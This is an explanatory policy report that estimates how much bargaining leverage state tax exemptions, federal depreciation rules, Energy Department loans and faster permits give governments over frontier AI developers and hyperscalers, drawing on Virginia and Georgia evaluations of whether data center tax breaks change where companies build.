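# How much leverage public support gives governments over frontier AI developers

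## What public support for AI data centers is, and what makes it leverage

AI models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of computer servers. Governments help companies build them by waiving taxes on the equipment, lending to electricity companies at low interest rates, leasing out public land, and speeding up permits and grid connections. Public support refers to all of this help. Some of it benefits frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, or ones close to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

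Governments also want things from these companies, such as the chance to test a new model before its release or better protection of the model against theft. A government could try to get these in exchange for public support, a trade that scholars of industrial policy call conditionality. *Regulating via Conditionality* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2025) adopts a definition in which one party tries to change another's behavior by attaching conditions to their relationship and "manipulating its cost–benefit calculation". How far a government can shift that calculation depends on what the firm would lose by refusing.

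### The firms, in the order money passes between them

Frontier AI developers need enormous amounts of computing capacity ("compute"). Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts that expense at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

A developer without its own machines rents them from a cloud company. The biggest cloud companies are hyperscalers, very large cloud or internet companies that build their own data centers. The term mainly refers to Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, though Meta builds for its own use and has no cloud division. Neoclouds are younger companies that rent out AI computing and pay for their equipment largely with debt; CoreWeave is the largest. The cloud company may rent its site or building from a landlord. Whoever operates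 the building buys power from a utility, the regional electricity company.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while the AI labs of Google and Meta use their parent companies' hardware, which also serves other purposes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI notes that xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its computing until Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a government that waives the tax on AI servers will most often be waiving it for one of those five companies.

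A developer can commit far more to renting than it spends on assets of its own. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, in the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), takes both figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Landlords, cloud companies and firms that lease out chips put up most of the capital, which they can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

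The chain is not always this orderly. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. Developers have also begun to skip the cloud company and lease directly from landlords. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI leased a whole campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* described early talks about a similar lease. A direct lease leaves one fewer company between the government's help and the developer.

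The industry measures a data center's size by its electrical power because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, calculates that a 100-megawatt data center running all year uses as much electricity as about 81,000 American homes, so a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, would supply roughly 810,000. The average US data center in 2025 was about 40 megawatts, so a gigawatt equals about 25 of them. OpenAI's computing fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The ten-gigawatt campus it leased from SB Energy is therefore planned at about five times the total capacity OpenAI was using eight months earlier.

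### The kinds of public support

Scott describes most of the state and local help in the table below. *Powering America's AI Future*, a Department of Energy web page on its data center programs, covers the federal loans and the offers of federal land.

| Kind of support | Who grants it | Who receives it | What it mainly saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and sometimes electricity | State legislature | The buyer of the equipment, often a cloud company | Money |
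| Reduction in property tax | County, city or local development agency | The owner of the site, building or equipment | Money |
| Worker training and roads, pipes or other infrastructure | State | The company building the data center | Money |
| Low-cost loan for power plants and lines | US Department of Energy | Utility or power plant owner | Money, and time if power arrives sooner |
| Lease of federal land | Federal agency | Landlord, cloud company or energy company | Time |
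| Faster environmental and building permits | Federal agencies; local governments for zoning | Landlord or cloud company | Time |
| Faster connection to the grid | Federal and state energy regulators | Whoever needs the electricity | Time |

The last column matters because a firm may value the two savings very differently. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic telling investors that customer demand for its products has consistently exceeded its available compute. Such a company loses sales every month that a finished building lacks electricity. The industry calls the time between choosing a site and having enough power to run it the "time to power." A government that shortens it may be giving the firm more than a tax exemption would, at little cost to its own budget.

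Headline figures can also overstate how much money public support saves. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion from the government at 4% interest when a bank would have charged 6%. The loan's face value is $1 billion, but the utility has to repay that, so it gains only about $20 million a year in lower interest. The subsidy value is the sum of those savings over the life of the loan, discounted to today. The Department of Energy's loan package to Georgia Power and Alabama Power has a face value of $26.5 billion, and the department estimates that it will save the two utilities' customers $7 billion.

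### When support becomes leverage

Leverage, as the word is used here, means the largest cost a government can attach to its support before the firm prefers to do something else. Let *V* be the value of the project to the firm with the support, and *A* the value of the firm's best alternative, which might be building elsewhere, building later, or building on the same site at full price. Let *K* be what a condition would cost the firm in money, delay or lost freedom. The firm accepts if what remains after paying for the condition is at least as good as the alternative, that is, if *V* − *K* ≥ *A*. Rearranged:

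*K* ≤ *V* − *A*

The leverage is the difference *V* − *A*. It does not depend directly on the size of the support, which is easy to miss when a government announces a package worth billions.

For example, suppose a company plans a data center that would be worth $1,000 million to it after all costs and taxes. State X offers to waive $200 million of those taxes, so building there is worth $1,200 million (*V*). State Y has an equally good site but offers nothing, so the company's best alternative is worth $1,000 million (*A*). X can therefore impose any condition that costs the company up to $200 million. If Y offers the same waiver, *A* rises to $1,200 million and X's leverage falls to zero. X would still give up $200 million in revenue, but the company would reject a condition that cost it even $1 million, because it could get the same waiver from Y without the condition.

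Small changes to the example restore some or all of the leverage. If Y's site is worth $50 million less, perhaps because power would arrive there later, X can ask for $50 million. If both states insist on the same condition, at a cost of $150 million, the company accepts it because it nets $1,050 million in either state and only $1,000 million if it refuses the help. By acting together, the states recover the full $200 million of leverage they lost by competing.

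The leverage from a tax exemption or cheap loan, *V* − *A*, also has a ceiling, which is the value of the subsidy, *S*. A firm that turns down a tax exemption can normally still build on the same site and pay the tax, which leaves it with *V* − *S*. Its best alternative is worth at least that much, so *V* − *A* cannot be larger than *S*. The ceiling does not apply in the same way to a lease of public land or a permit the project needs, because a firm that refuses those cannot build on that site. The leverage is then the full difference in value between this site and the next best one.

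*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery 2025) models competition between US states for new plants as an auction in which the bids rise until one state is left. The winning subsidy only just compensates the firm for passing over the runner-up. According to the Microeconomic Insights summary of the paper, it equals the extra profit the firm would make in the runner-up state plus the subsidy that state offered. The firm's profit plus subsidy is therefore the same in the winning state (*V*) as in the runner-up state (*A*), so the winner has no leverage in this model.

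A state in that position can still get a firm to accept a condition, but it has to pay for it. Slattery estimates that if a winning state raised its corporate tax rate by one percentage point, it would need to add $11 million to its offer to attract a manufacturing firm of average size. A safety condition would presumably work like the tax, so the state would have to raise its subsidy by whatever the condition cost the firm. A state legislature may doubt that its own taxpayers should fund that increase.

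The auction model fits data centers imperfectly. Slattery studied about 400 deals that governments negotiated with individual firms from 2002 to 2017, but many data center exemptions are set by state law and open to any company that meets a threshold. Kansas, for example, requires at least $250 million of investment and 20 jobs within two years. A company building a large AI data center would meet those terms anyway, so *K* is close to zero and the condition changes little. Because these offers are fixed, governments don't raise their bids to compete for a company, and a gap between *V* and *A* could persist. But a company's alternative to one state's exemption is very often another state's, because about 38 to 40 states offer them, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost for Citizens*.

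That number may fall. Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Meta and Google risk losing exemptions meant to last for decades, and Washington State's governor has proposed to end the last one there. A state that withdraws its exemption gives up its own leverage but adds to that of the states still offering support, because the firms' alternatives get worse.

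### Four questions

The inequality leaves four things to find out before anyone can say that a government has leverage over a frontier developer:

1. How large is the support?
2. Does it reach the developer?
3. What would the firm do without it?
4. Can the body that grants it set and enforce conditions about AI?

The size of public support comes first because it limits what a government can ask for in return. If the subsidy value of an exemption is small relative to a firm's data center spending, even a government with no rivals can ask for only a small concession. The comparison has to use subsidy values and assign a monetary value to time.

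The second question arises because *V*, *A* and *K* have to belong to the same firm. A condition about how a company tests its models imposes a cost on the developer, while the tax exemption may go to a landlord that doesn't train models. If the landlord saves $200 million and passes on half of it in lower rent, the developer gains $100 million, and it would look for another landlord if the condition cost more than that. The benefit of a loan to a utility is spread even more widely, across millions of household and business customers. Governments can try to reach the developer through a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges the recipient to impose the government's conditions on its tenants or customers. The landlord then has to weigh the support against the risk of losing the tenant.

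*A*, what the firm would do without the support, is the hardest of the four to establish because the firm never carries out that plan if it gets the support. The firm also knows its alternatives better than the government does and has an incentive to make them sound attractive. Slattery describes firms going back and forth between states, telling each about the other's offer. Researchers therefore try to estimate the but-for share, the fraction of supported investment that would not have happened in that place without the support. A low share means that most firms would have come anyway. Their best alternative was to build on the same site without the subsidy, so the most a government could have asked of them was the value of the subsidy.

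Local governments control zoning and many property tax deals, and state commissions approve the large power connections, as Scott explains. A different body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models. A county that wanted a safety condition would need outside expertise to write it and to check that the developer complied.

Enforcement also requires that the government can take the support away. Bulfone and colleagues call this disciplinary capacity and argue that support without it amounts to corporate welfare. Some kinds of support are easier to take away than others. Data centers replace their servers every few years, so a state with a tax break on replacement servers has something to withhold long after the building opens. Washington's lawmakers ended their state's break, and the governor's office expects the change to raise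 $60 million a year. Once a data center is running, however, no agency can take back the months it gained from faster permits.

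## How large public support is next to private capital spending

The four hyperscalers plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026 on buildings, servers and other long-lived assets. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) takes these figures from the companies' October earnings reports. In January, their plans had totaled about $640 billion.

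The top of the range, $740 billion, is only a rough yardstick for public support because it covers spending worldwide, while a tax exemption in Georgia helps only with what a company builds there. The figure also includes spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and the rest went to its other businesses.

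The total also leaves out a good deal of data center construction. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure from $190 billion to $175 billion in July without changing its plans. The July edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) explains that Microsoft had begun to assume its data centers last 25 years instead of 15, which turned many future leases into a type that companies do not count as capital spending. Meta is funding only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of new data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and it will rent them once they open. The $740 billion also excludes Oracle, SpaceX, the neoclouds and the landlords.

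### State and local taxes

States help data centers mainly through sales tax exemptions. A company that buys $100 million of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax would ordinarily owe $6 million, and the exemption cancels that bill. Good Jobs First, an advocacy group that tracks business subsidies and wants states to stop granting these, compiled the revenue losses that states disclose. Its findings, which AutoInformed republished, include these four:

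| State | Annual loss | Period | Taxes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion | Fiscal 2026, projected | Probably state and local |
| Virginia | $1.9 billion | Fiscal 2025 | State and local |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion | 2025 | Unspecified |
| Texas | $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2026, projected | State |

Together they come to about $7.3 billion, or 1% of $740 billion.

That 1% is a very rough estimate. Two of the losses are for 2025, while the spending is for 2026, and amounts in this industry can change a lot in a year. The savings that Virginia's data center operators reported, for example, grew by half between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. It is also unclear whether Georgia's $2.5 billion includes the $1.1 billion that the state's cities and counties expect to lose in 2026. It probably does, because the state reached $2.5 billion by raising an earlier estimate by 664%. That increase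 suggests the earlier estimate was the $327 million that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution attributed to the governor's budget office, and the newspaper's past figures for the same programs combined state and local taxes.

The total omits many losses. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists 14 states that did not disclose theirs, including Louisiana, Mississippi, Iowa and North Carolina. Indiana was also on the list, but has since revealed that its exemption had cost it $655 million as of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Illinois stopped publishing its annual figure in fiscal 2023. The total also excludes property tax breaks, which are the main form of help in some places. Oregon has no sales tax to waive, so its local governments instead reduced property taxes by $616 million between 2016 and 2025 for data centers owned by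 Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta.

But even to raise the ratio from 1% to 2%, the omitted losses would have to equal those of Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Texas combined. The ratio is also overstated in one respect, because some of the $7.3 billion went to companies whose spending is not in the $740 billion. Ohio has granted exemptions to the data center developers CyrusOne, EdgeConneX and Vantage as well as to Amazon, Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*.

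States have been very bad at estimating how much revenue they lose to sales tax exemptions for data centers. Bloomberg Government reported that Ohio expected to forgo $142 million in its next fiscal year. Months later, the state disclosed a loss of $1.6 billion for 2025, and the governor stopped accepting new applicants. Because an exemption has no spending cap, the state loses revenue every time a data center buys something, and it may not learn the amount until long afterwards.

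It is safer to compare what a group of companies saved with what the same companies invested in the same place and year. Virginia collects both numbers. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) adds up the filings of 56 operators that used the exemption in fiscal 2025. They invested $48.6 billion, of which $33.2 billion went to exempt equipment and software, and they saved $1.94 billion in tax. The saving was 4% of the investment. It was also 4% in fiscal 2024, on $32 billion. The operators reported these amounts themselves and no agency checked them, but the ratio makes sense arithmetically:

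saving as a share of investment = tax rate × share of investment that is exempt

In Virginia the operators saved 5.85% on exempt purchases, which made up 68% of their investment, so they saved about 4% of the total. That percentage rises over the life of a building, because the operator constructs it once but replaces the servers about every five years. After two replacements at the original price, the operator would have saved about 5% of its total spending.

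Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), a National Taxpayers Union paper, cites a model of a data center with $1 billion of capital investment, taxed at the average American sales tax rate. Without an exemption, its owner would pay $58.3 million in the first year, or 5.8% of the investment, and then an average of $9.7 million a year as it replaced equipment. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins 2026) estimates that repealing exemptions could raise costs by more than 7%.

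So a company that builds in a state with an exemption saves roughly 4% to 7% of what it spends there. This figure matters more for leverage than the 1% does, because a state bargains over an individual project, and the company's spending in Ireland or Malaysia does not make the exemption on that project less valuable.

A tax exemption worth a few percent of spending can also be large relative to profit. The model data center in Walczak's paper earns $33 million a year before sales tax, so the first-year sales tax bill would take almost two years of profit. But $33 million is a low return on $1 billion. If the same data center earned $150 million a year, the tax would cost less than five months of profit. The exemption means much more to a company with slim margins than to one whose customers are waiting for computing capacity.

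The formula also explains why an exemption can overwhelm a state budget without becoming more attractive to companies, which save the same few cents on the dollar however much the state loses in total. When Texas created its exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected to lose at most $14 million over a two-year budget. *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (Gainey, 2026) reports that the state now projects a loss of more than $3 billion for 2028 and 2029, about two hundred times the original forecast. According to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026), the exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022, more than $150 million in 2023, and at least $1.3 billion in 2026.

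The state's net loss is smaller than the company's saving because data centers pay other taxes. Virginia's legislative auditors estimate that the exemption saved data centers an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, and that the business it attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) notes that this leaves out local taxes, which are substantial. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, the center of the state's industry, expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year. The company's saving still limits the government's leverage, but tax revenue affects how willing officials are to risk a refusal, and it gives Loudoun good reason to be careful.

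### The federal deduction for new equipment

Companies pay federal income tax on their profits after deducting costs such as equipment. Ordinarily a company has to deduct the cost of equipment gradually as it wears out, which is called depreciation. Under 100% bonus depreciation, it can deduct the whole cost in the first year. The journalist Groz recounts in The American Prospect that Congress used versions of this to stimulate the economy after the September 11 attacks and again after the Great Recession. The most recent version was due to expire until the One Big Beautiful Bill Act made it permanent in 2025.

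Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the same total sooner. A company that deducts the full cost of a $100 server this year cannot deduct anything for it next year, so it pays less tax now and more later, as though the Treasury had given it an interest-free loan.

The value of that loan can be calculated for a company that buys $100 of servers and pays the federal tax rate of 21%. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, the company deducts 20% of the cost in the first year, then 32%, 19.2%, 11.52%, 11.52% and 5.76%. The schedule runs into a sixth year because it treats the equipment as bought halfway through the first. The last column discounts each amount at 8% a year because a dollar of tax due later costs less than a dollar due now.

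| Year | Tax saved, immediate deduction | Tax saved, five-year schedule | Difference | Difference in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $4.20 | +$16.80 | +$16.80 |
| 2 | 0 | $6.72 | −$6.72 | −$6.22 |
| 3 | 0 | $4.03 | −$4.03 | −$3.46 |
| 4 | 0 | $2.42 | −$2.42 | −$1.92 |
| 5 | 0 | $2.42 | −$2.42 | −$1.78 |
| 6 | 0 | $1.21 | −$1.21 | −$0.82 |
| Total | $21.00 | $21.00 | 0 | +$2.60 |

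In symbols, with a tax rate *τ*, a discount rate *r* and a fraction *d*ₜ of the cost deductible *t* years after the purchase:

gain per dollar of equipment = *τ* × (1 − Σ *d*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ)

The company has $16.80 more cash at the end of the first year, but it is only $2.60 richer. That gain depends on the discount rate, and is about $1.70 at 5% and about $3.60 at 12%, a rate that might suit a company with high borrowing costs. A company without taxable profits gains less because it has no tax bill to postpone.

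The deduction also generally excludes the data center building, but about two-thirds of the spending goes to equipment that qualifies. The share was 68% in Virginia's filings. Alphabet put 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, and Microsoft reported that roughly two-thirds of its second-quarter spending went to short-lived assets. Two-thirds of 2.6% is about 1.7%, so bonus depreciation is worth around $17 million on a $1 billion project in the United States.

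Figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a tax research group, suggest something far larger. According to Gardner (2026), *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported $315 billion of US profits for 2025 and paid 4.9% of that in tax, or about $15 billion. At a 21% rate they would have owed about $66 billion, and Gardner counts the $51 billion difference as tax breaks. A later ITEP analysis, which Groz describes, puts the 2025 tax breaks of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase at $83 billion. That equals 11% of the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending, although two of the six companies are not hyperscalers.

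Much of the $83 billion is unrelated to data centers. Meta's savings came mostly from the tax treatment of research and development, which cut its tax by $12.6 billion, and Alphabet saved $3.9 billion through a tax break for exporting products tied to its intellectual property. Depreciation saved Microsoft close to $12 billion and Amazon $6.5 billion.

Even that $18.5 billion is mostly postponed tax. ITEP measures how much less a company paid in a given year, which corresponds to the $16.80 in the table, not the $2.60. If the two companies' savings were all postponed tax, they would be worth about 15% of the headline amount in today's money, or $2.9 billion. The true value may be somewhat higher, because tax due on older servers presumably reduces the saving each company reports for the year.

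ITEP could fairly reply that repayment never seems to come. As long as a company buys more servers each year than the year before, its new deductions outweigh the ones it has used up, and the amount it owes the Treasury keeps growing. But the gain on each year's purchases is still $2.60 per $100. First-year cash is the right measure for working out how much money a company has available to build with this year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, so they may care about the timing more than an 8% discount rate implies.

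### Government loans

The Department of Energy's $26.5 billion package for Southern Company's Georgia Power and Alabama Power would equal 3.6% of the hyperscalers' capital spending at face value, but its subsidy value is much smaller.

The Treasury lends the money and the Energy Department guarantees repayment, Latitude Media explained. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026), the loans will reduce Southern's interest costs by over $300 million a year once fully drawn. That is equivalent to cutting the interest rate by about 1.1 percentage points.

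The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Lowering Electricity Costs in Georgia and Alabama* (2026) puts customer savings at $7.3 billion. At $300 million a year, savings would take about 24 years to reach that total, so it appears to be an undiscounted sum over the life of the loans. Discounted at 8%, those 24 years of savings are worth about $3.2 billion today, which makes the subsidy value 12% of the loans' face value.

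Two other loans suggest that Southern got a comparatively good deal. The Biden administration approved a $15 billion loan guarantee for the Californian utility PG&E on its last day, which was supposed to save customers more than $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the loan. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026) describes a loan of up to $3.26 billion that should save customers about $685 million over 30 years. That is also about 0.7% of the loan a year, and the total savings are worth roughly $260 million in today's money.

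Data centers receive only part of these savings, since the utilities' other customers share them. The Southern loans pay for more than 200 projects, including new gas plants, transmission lines and license renewals for nuclear reactors. The new power plants may be worth more to a data center than the lower interest if they bring electricity sooner. But Southern plans to spend $81 billion between 2025 and 2029, about three times the value of the loans, and would presumably have built many of the same plants with private money.

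### Whether a tax exemption is a subsidy

The state exemptions are the largest item in this accounting, but some tax experts deny that they belong in it. Walczak argues that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on what businesses use to produce it. If a state taxes the servers that run a supermarket's inventory system, part of the tax ends up in the price of the groceries. The same happens with the systems that the farmer, the food factory and the trucking company use, so the shopper pays tax on several layers of tax. Most economists dislike this effect, which they call pyramiding.

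States usually respect this principle for factories. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 fully or partly exempt manufacturing machinery by right, so any manufacturer gets the exemption without promising anything. Data centers came later and did not fit legal definitions written for companies that make physical goods, so states created separate exemptions for them, with conditions about investment and jobs. Only New York and West Virginia exempt the equipment of all data centers by right. Walczak points out that Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year on manufacturing, many times what it forgoes on data centers, and hardly anyone calls that a giveaway. On this view, a data center that pays no sales tax on its servers is getting ordinary tax treatment, but usually has to meet extra conditions to get it.

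The Tax Foundation and the Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* take the same side, but they are not really independent, because Walczak wrote the Tax Foundation's analysis and the Reason Foundation cites his work. The Reason Foundation also notes that a 2024 study of sales tax history by Karl Frieden and Fredrick Nicely found that service businesses did not typically receive exemptions as generous as those for manufacturers. A cloud company sells services, so what counts as "ordinary treatment" depends on which businesses it is compared with.

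Good Jobs First's baseline is the tax a company would owe without the exemption. Its *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies* describes the exemptions, which can last as long as 40 years, as giving big technology companies billions of dollars "in exchange for few jobs". It also argues that most of the states that don't disclose their revenue losses are violating national accounting standards for governments.

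Walczak has the stronger argument about how to design a sales tax. If every state should exempt business equipment, a data center's exemption is no more a subsidy than a car factory's. But this distinction matters less for leverage, because a company that loses its exemption has to pay the same $58 million on a $1 billion data center whether the law calls the exemption a subsidy or a structural feature of the tax.

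The exemption gives a government leverage only if it can refuse it to a particular company, as Virginia can. An operator has to sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency, promising at least $150 million of investment and 50 jobs in most places, and it has to repay the tax if it falls short. The paperwork that Walczak objects to would let Virginia require another promise. If the state exempted servers by right, as he recommends, data centers would save as much money, but Virginia would have nothing to bargain with. Bonus depreciation already works that way. Any profitable company that buys qualifying equipment can use it, and the tax authorities cannot withhold it from a developer over how it tests its models.

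### The total

The combined estimates span a wide range. The low column includes only the four states' sales tax losses and the value of Microsoft's and Amazon's depreciation savings in 2025. The high column shows the total if the hyperscalers spend all $740 billion in American states that exempt their equipment from sales tax, at the 5.8% rate in Walczak's paper, and data centers receive the entire benefit of the Southern and AEP Texas loans. Both columns reduce the sales tax savings by 21%, because a company that pays sales tax on a server can deduct it from its federal taxable income.

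| Support | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| State and local sales tax exemptions | $7.3 billion (1.0%) | $43.1 billion (5.8%) |
| Federal tax deduction lost on those savings | −$1.5 billion (−0.2%) | −$9.1 billion (−1.2%) |
| Bonus depreciation | $2.9 billion (0.4%) | $12.8 billion (1.7%) |
| Energy Department loans | 0 | $3.4 billion (0.5%) |
| Total, as a share of $740 billion | About $9 billion (1.2%) | About $50 billion (6.8%) |

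The high total is implausible for the companies as a whole because they build in many countries. Excluding the loans, it is a reasonable guide to a single large project in a state with an exemption. Neither column includes property tax reductions or the value of getting permits and electricity sooner, which depends on how much a data center earns in a month.

Governments can bargain with only some of this money. After subtracting the lost federal deduction, the state exemption on a $10 billion campus would be worth about $320 million at Virginia's 4% rate and about $460 million at the average American tax rate. The campus would also gain about $170 million from bonus depreciation, but Congress would have to change the tax law before anyone could attach a condition to that benefit.

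## Whether tax breaks decide where data centers are built

How much a state can ask for in return for a $320 million exemption depends on where the company would build without it. For a whole program, researchers measure this with the but-for share, the share of investment that depended on the support. Official estimates for data centers have been 90% and 30%, and groups that want to abolish the exemptions argue as though it were close to zero.

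Researchers have to infer the share of site choices that a tax exemption decided, because they can't observe what the same company would have chosen without it. Some ask companies what they would have done. Others measure how much the exemption cuts a company's costs, then apply earlier findings on how strongly businesses respond to costs. Statistical studies compare data center growth in places with and without exemptions.

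Business incentives in general seem to change few firms' decisions about where to locate. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it. He added that many of the studies probably overestimated the effect. Data centers could be more responsive than most businesses, because they spend so much on equipment that a sales tax exemption is unusually valuable.

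### Virginia's 90%

The highest estimate comes from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programs for Virginia's legislature. Economists at the University of Virginia calculated for the report that the exemption had saved data centers about $400 million from fiscal 2010 through 2017, or 21% of the data centers' estimated operating costs over 20 years. Using a scale that Bartik had developed from incentives across the country, they estimated that a saving of that size could account for up to 90% of the data centers' activity.

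JLARC acknowledged that this method considers only costs, not the other factors that affect where a company builds. A bigger problem is that the operating costs apparently leave out most of the servers and buildings. If $400 million is 21% of those costs, they come to about $1.9 billion over 20 years, but the same data centers had already invested about $11.6 billion by 2017. JLARC put the exemption at only $33 for every $1,000 invested, or 3.3%.

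That difference could greatly change the answer. If Bartik's scale were a straight line that reached 90% at a saving of 21%, a saving of 3.3% would account for only 14% of activity. If each additional point of savings instead won over the same fraction of the companies still undecided, the share would be about 30%. These calculations are rough, and the scale was not designed for costs that consist mostly of equipment, which is also a reason to doubt the 90% figure.

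JLARC also interviewed company representatives, who ranked incentives among their top four considerations. All of them said the exemption had decided their choice when two sites had similar costs. This is a weaker claim than the 90% figure because it covers only those cases. The representatives also knew that the legislature would read JLARC's findings before deciding the future of their tax break.

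Five years later, JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) drew on nearly 40 interviews with 12 companies and developers, all of whom said that letting the exemption expire would hurt the state's ability to attract new data centers and keep existing ones. JLARC did not update the 90% figure in its discussion of the exemption, and concluded that it is impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption matters.

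The 2024 report added a comparison of markets. All the leading American data center markets except those in California and northern New Jersey are in states that exempt the equipment from sales tax or have no sales tax. JLARC considers these two markets small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York's financial industry. But land is expensive in both, and California's electricity is among the most expensive in the country, so they might have stayed small even with an exemption.

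### Georgia's 30%

Georgia's first estimate assumed the same 90% share as Virginia's. In 2022, too few companies had used Georgia's exemption for researchers to publish the companies' tax data, so the state's evaluators relied on JLARC's 2019 work, which they called "highly rigorous".

Two researchers at the University of Georgia later replaced this assumption with an estimate. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, had state records on 34 data centers that used the exemption or had applied for it, along with a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states. They used a fixed effects regression, which in its simplest form looks like this:

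activity in state *s* in year *t* = *a*ₛ + *b* × exemptionₛₜ + *c* × other factorsₛₜ + error

The constant *a*ₛ differs by state and absorbs lasting advantages such as a mild climate. The other factors in the Georgia model include electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. Any remaining growth that coincides with having an exemption shows up in *b*, and dividing that growth by total activity gives the but-for share. Justice and Shepherd estimated this share at 30%, which implies that 70% of Georgia's data center construction would have happened anyway.

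The 30% estimate also has weaknesses. Justice and Shepherd measured activity by employment, but they had no employment figures for most data centers, so they estimated them from floor area. An AI data center full of expensive chips therefore counts about as much as an older one of the same size. They also published no margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether 10% or 50% would fit the data almost as well. Finally, legislatures may tend to pass exemptions when a boom is already on its way, in which case the estimate includes some growth that would have happened without the exemption.

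Even so, the 30% deserves more weight than the 90%, because it comes from data on where companies built. The true share may also have fallen over time. Justice and Shepherd suggest that exemptions lose some of their effect as more states offer them, and that a market like Atlanta keeps growing once it has skilled workers and suppliers.

Whether the exemption costs Georgia money overall depends on how much data center activity it attracted that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The state waived an estimated $474 million of its sales tax in 2025, but it would never have collected the part owed on that activity. If the exemption attracted 30% of the activity, the state lost about $332 million in sales tax and gained about $42 million in other state taxes. At 90%, it would have lost only $47 million and gained about $125 million.

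Critics put the but-for share lower still. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) calls the exemptions "absolutely unnecessary" for an industry dominated by some of the world's most valuable companies. Justice and Shepherd point out that this treats the share as zero. High profits show that a company could afford the tax, but a profitable company still prefers the cheaper of two equally good sites.

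The order in which companies make the decision is better evidence for the critics. According to Justice and Shepherd, a company first rules out places prone to natural disasters and looks for good infrastructure and cheap, plentiful electricity. It usually considers subsidies only after it has a shortlist. An exemption therefore can't make up for a bad site, but it can determine which shortlisted site the company picks. Industry representatives told the Georgia researchers that having an exemption might not "seal the deal" but that lacking one can "kill the deal".

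### The answer depends on who asks

In 2009, North Carolina and Virginia were competing for an Apple data center. When Apple seemed to favor Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia broadened its own tax exemption the next year, partly in response.

If the incentive did sway Apple, the but-for share for that project was 100% for North Carolina but zero for the United States, because Apple would otherwise have built in Virginia. The contest also left both states with exemptions to offer the next company. Virginia was only the seventh state to adopt one, in 2008. JLARC counted 28 states with exemptions in 2019 and 34 in 2024. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) puts the number of states with tax incentives at 36.

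When nearly every state offers the same exemptions, they mostly cancel out. They still make it a few percent cheaper to build in the United States, which might bring forward some projects or keep a few from going abroad. But a company that cannot get enough chips or electricity will not build much more just because its servers cost 5% less. So most of Georgia's 30% is probably construction that other states would have received.

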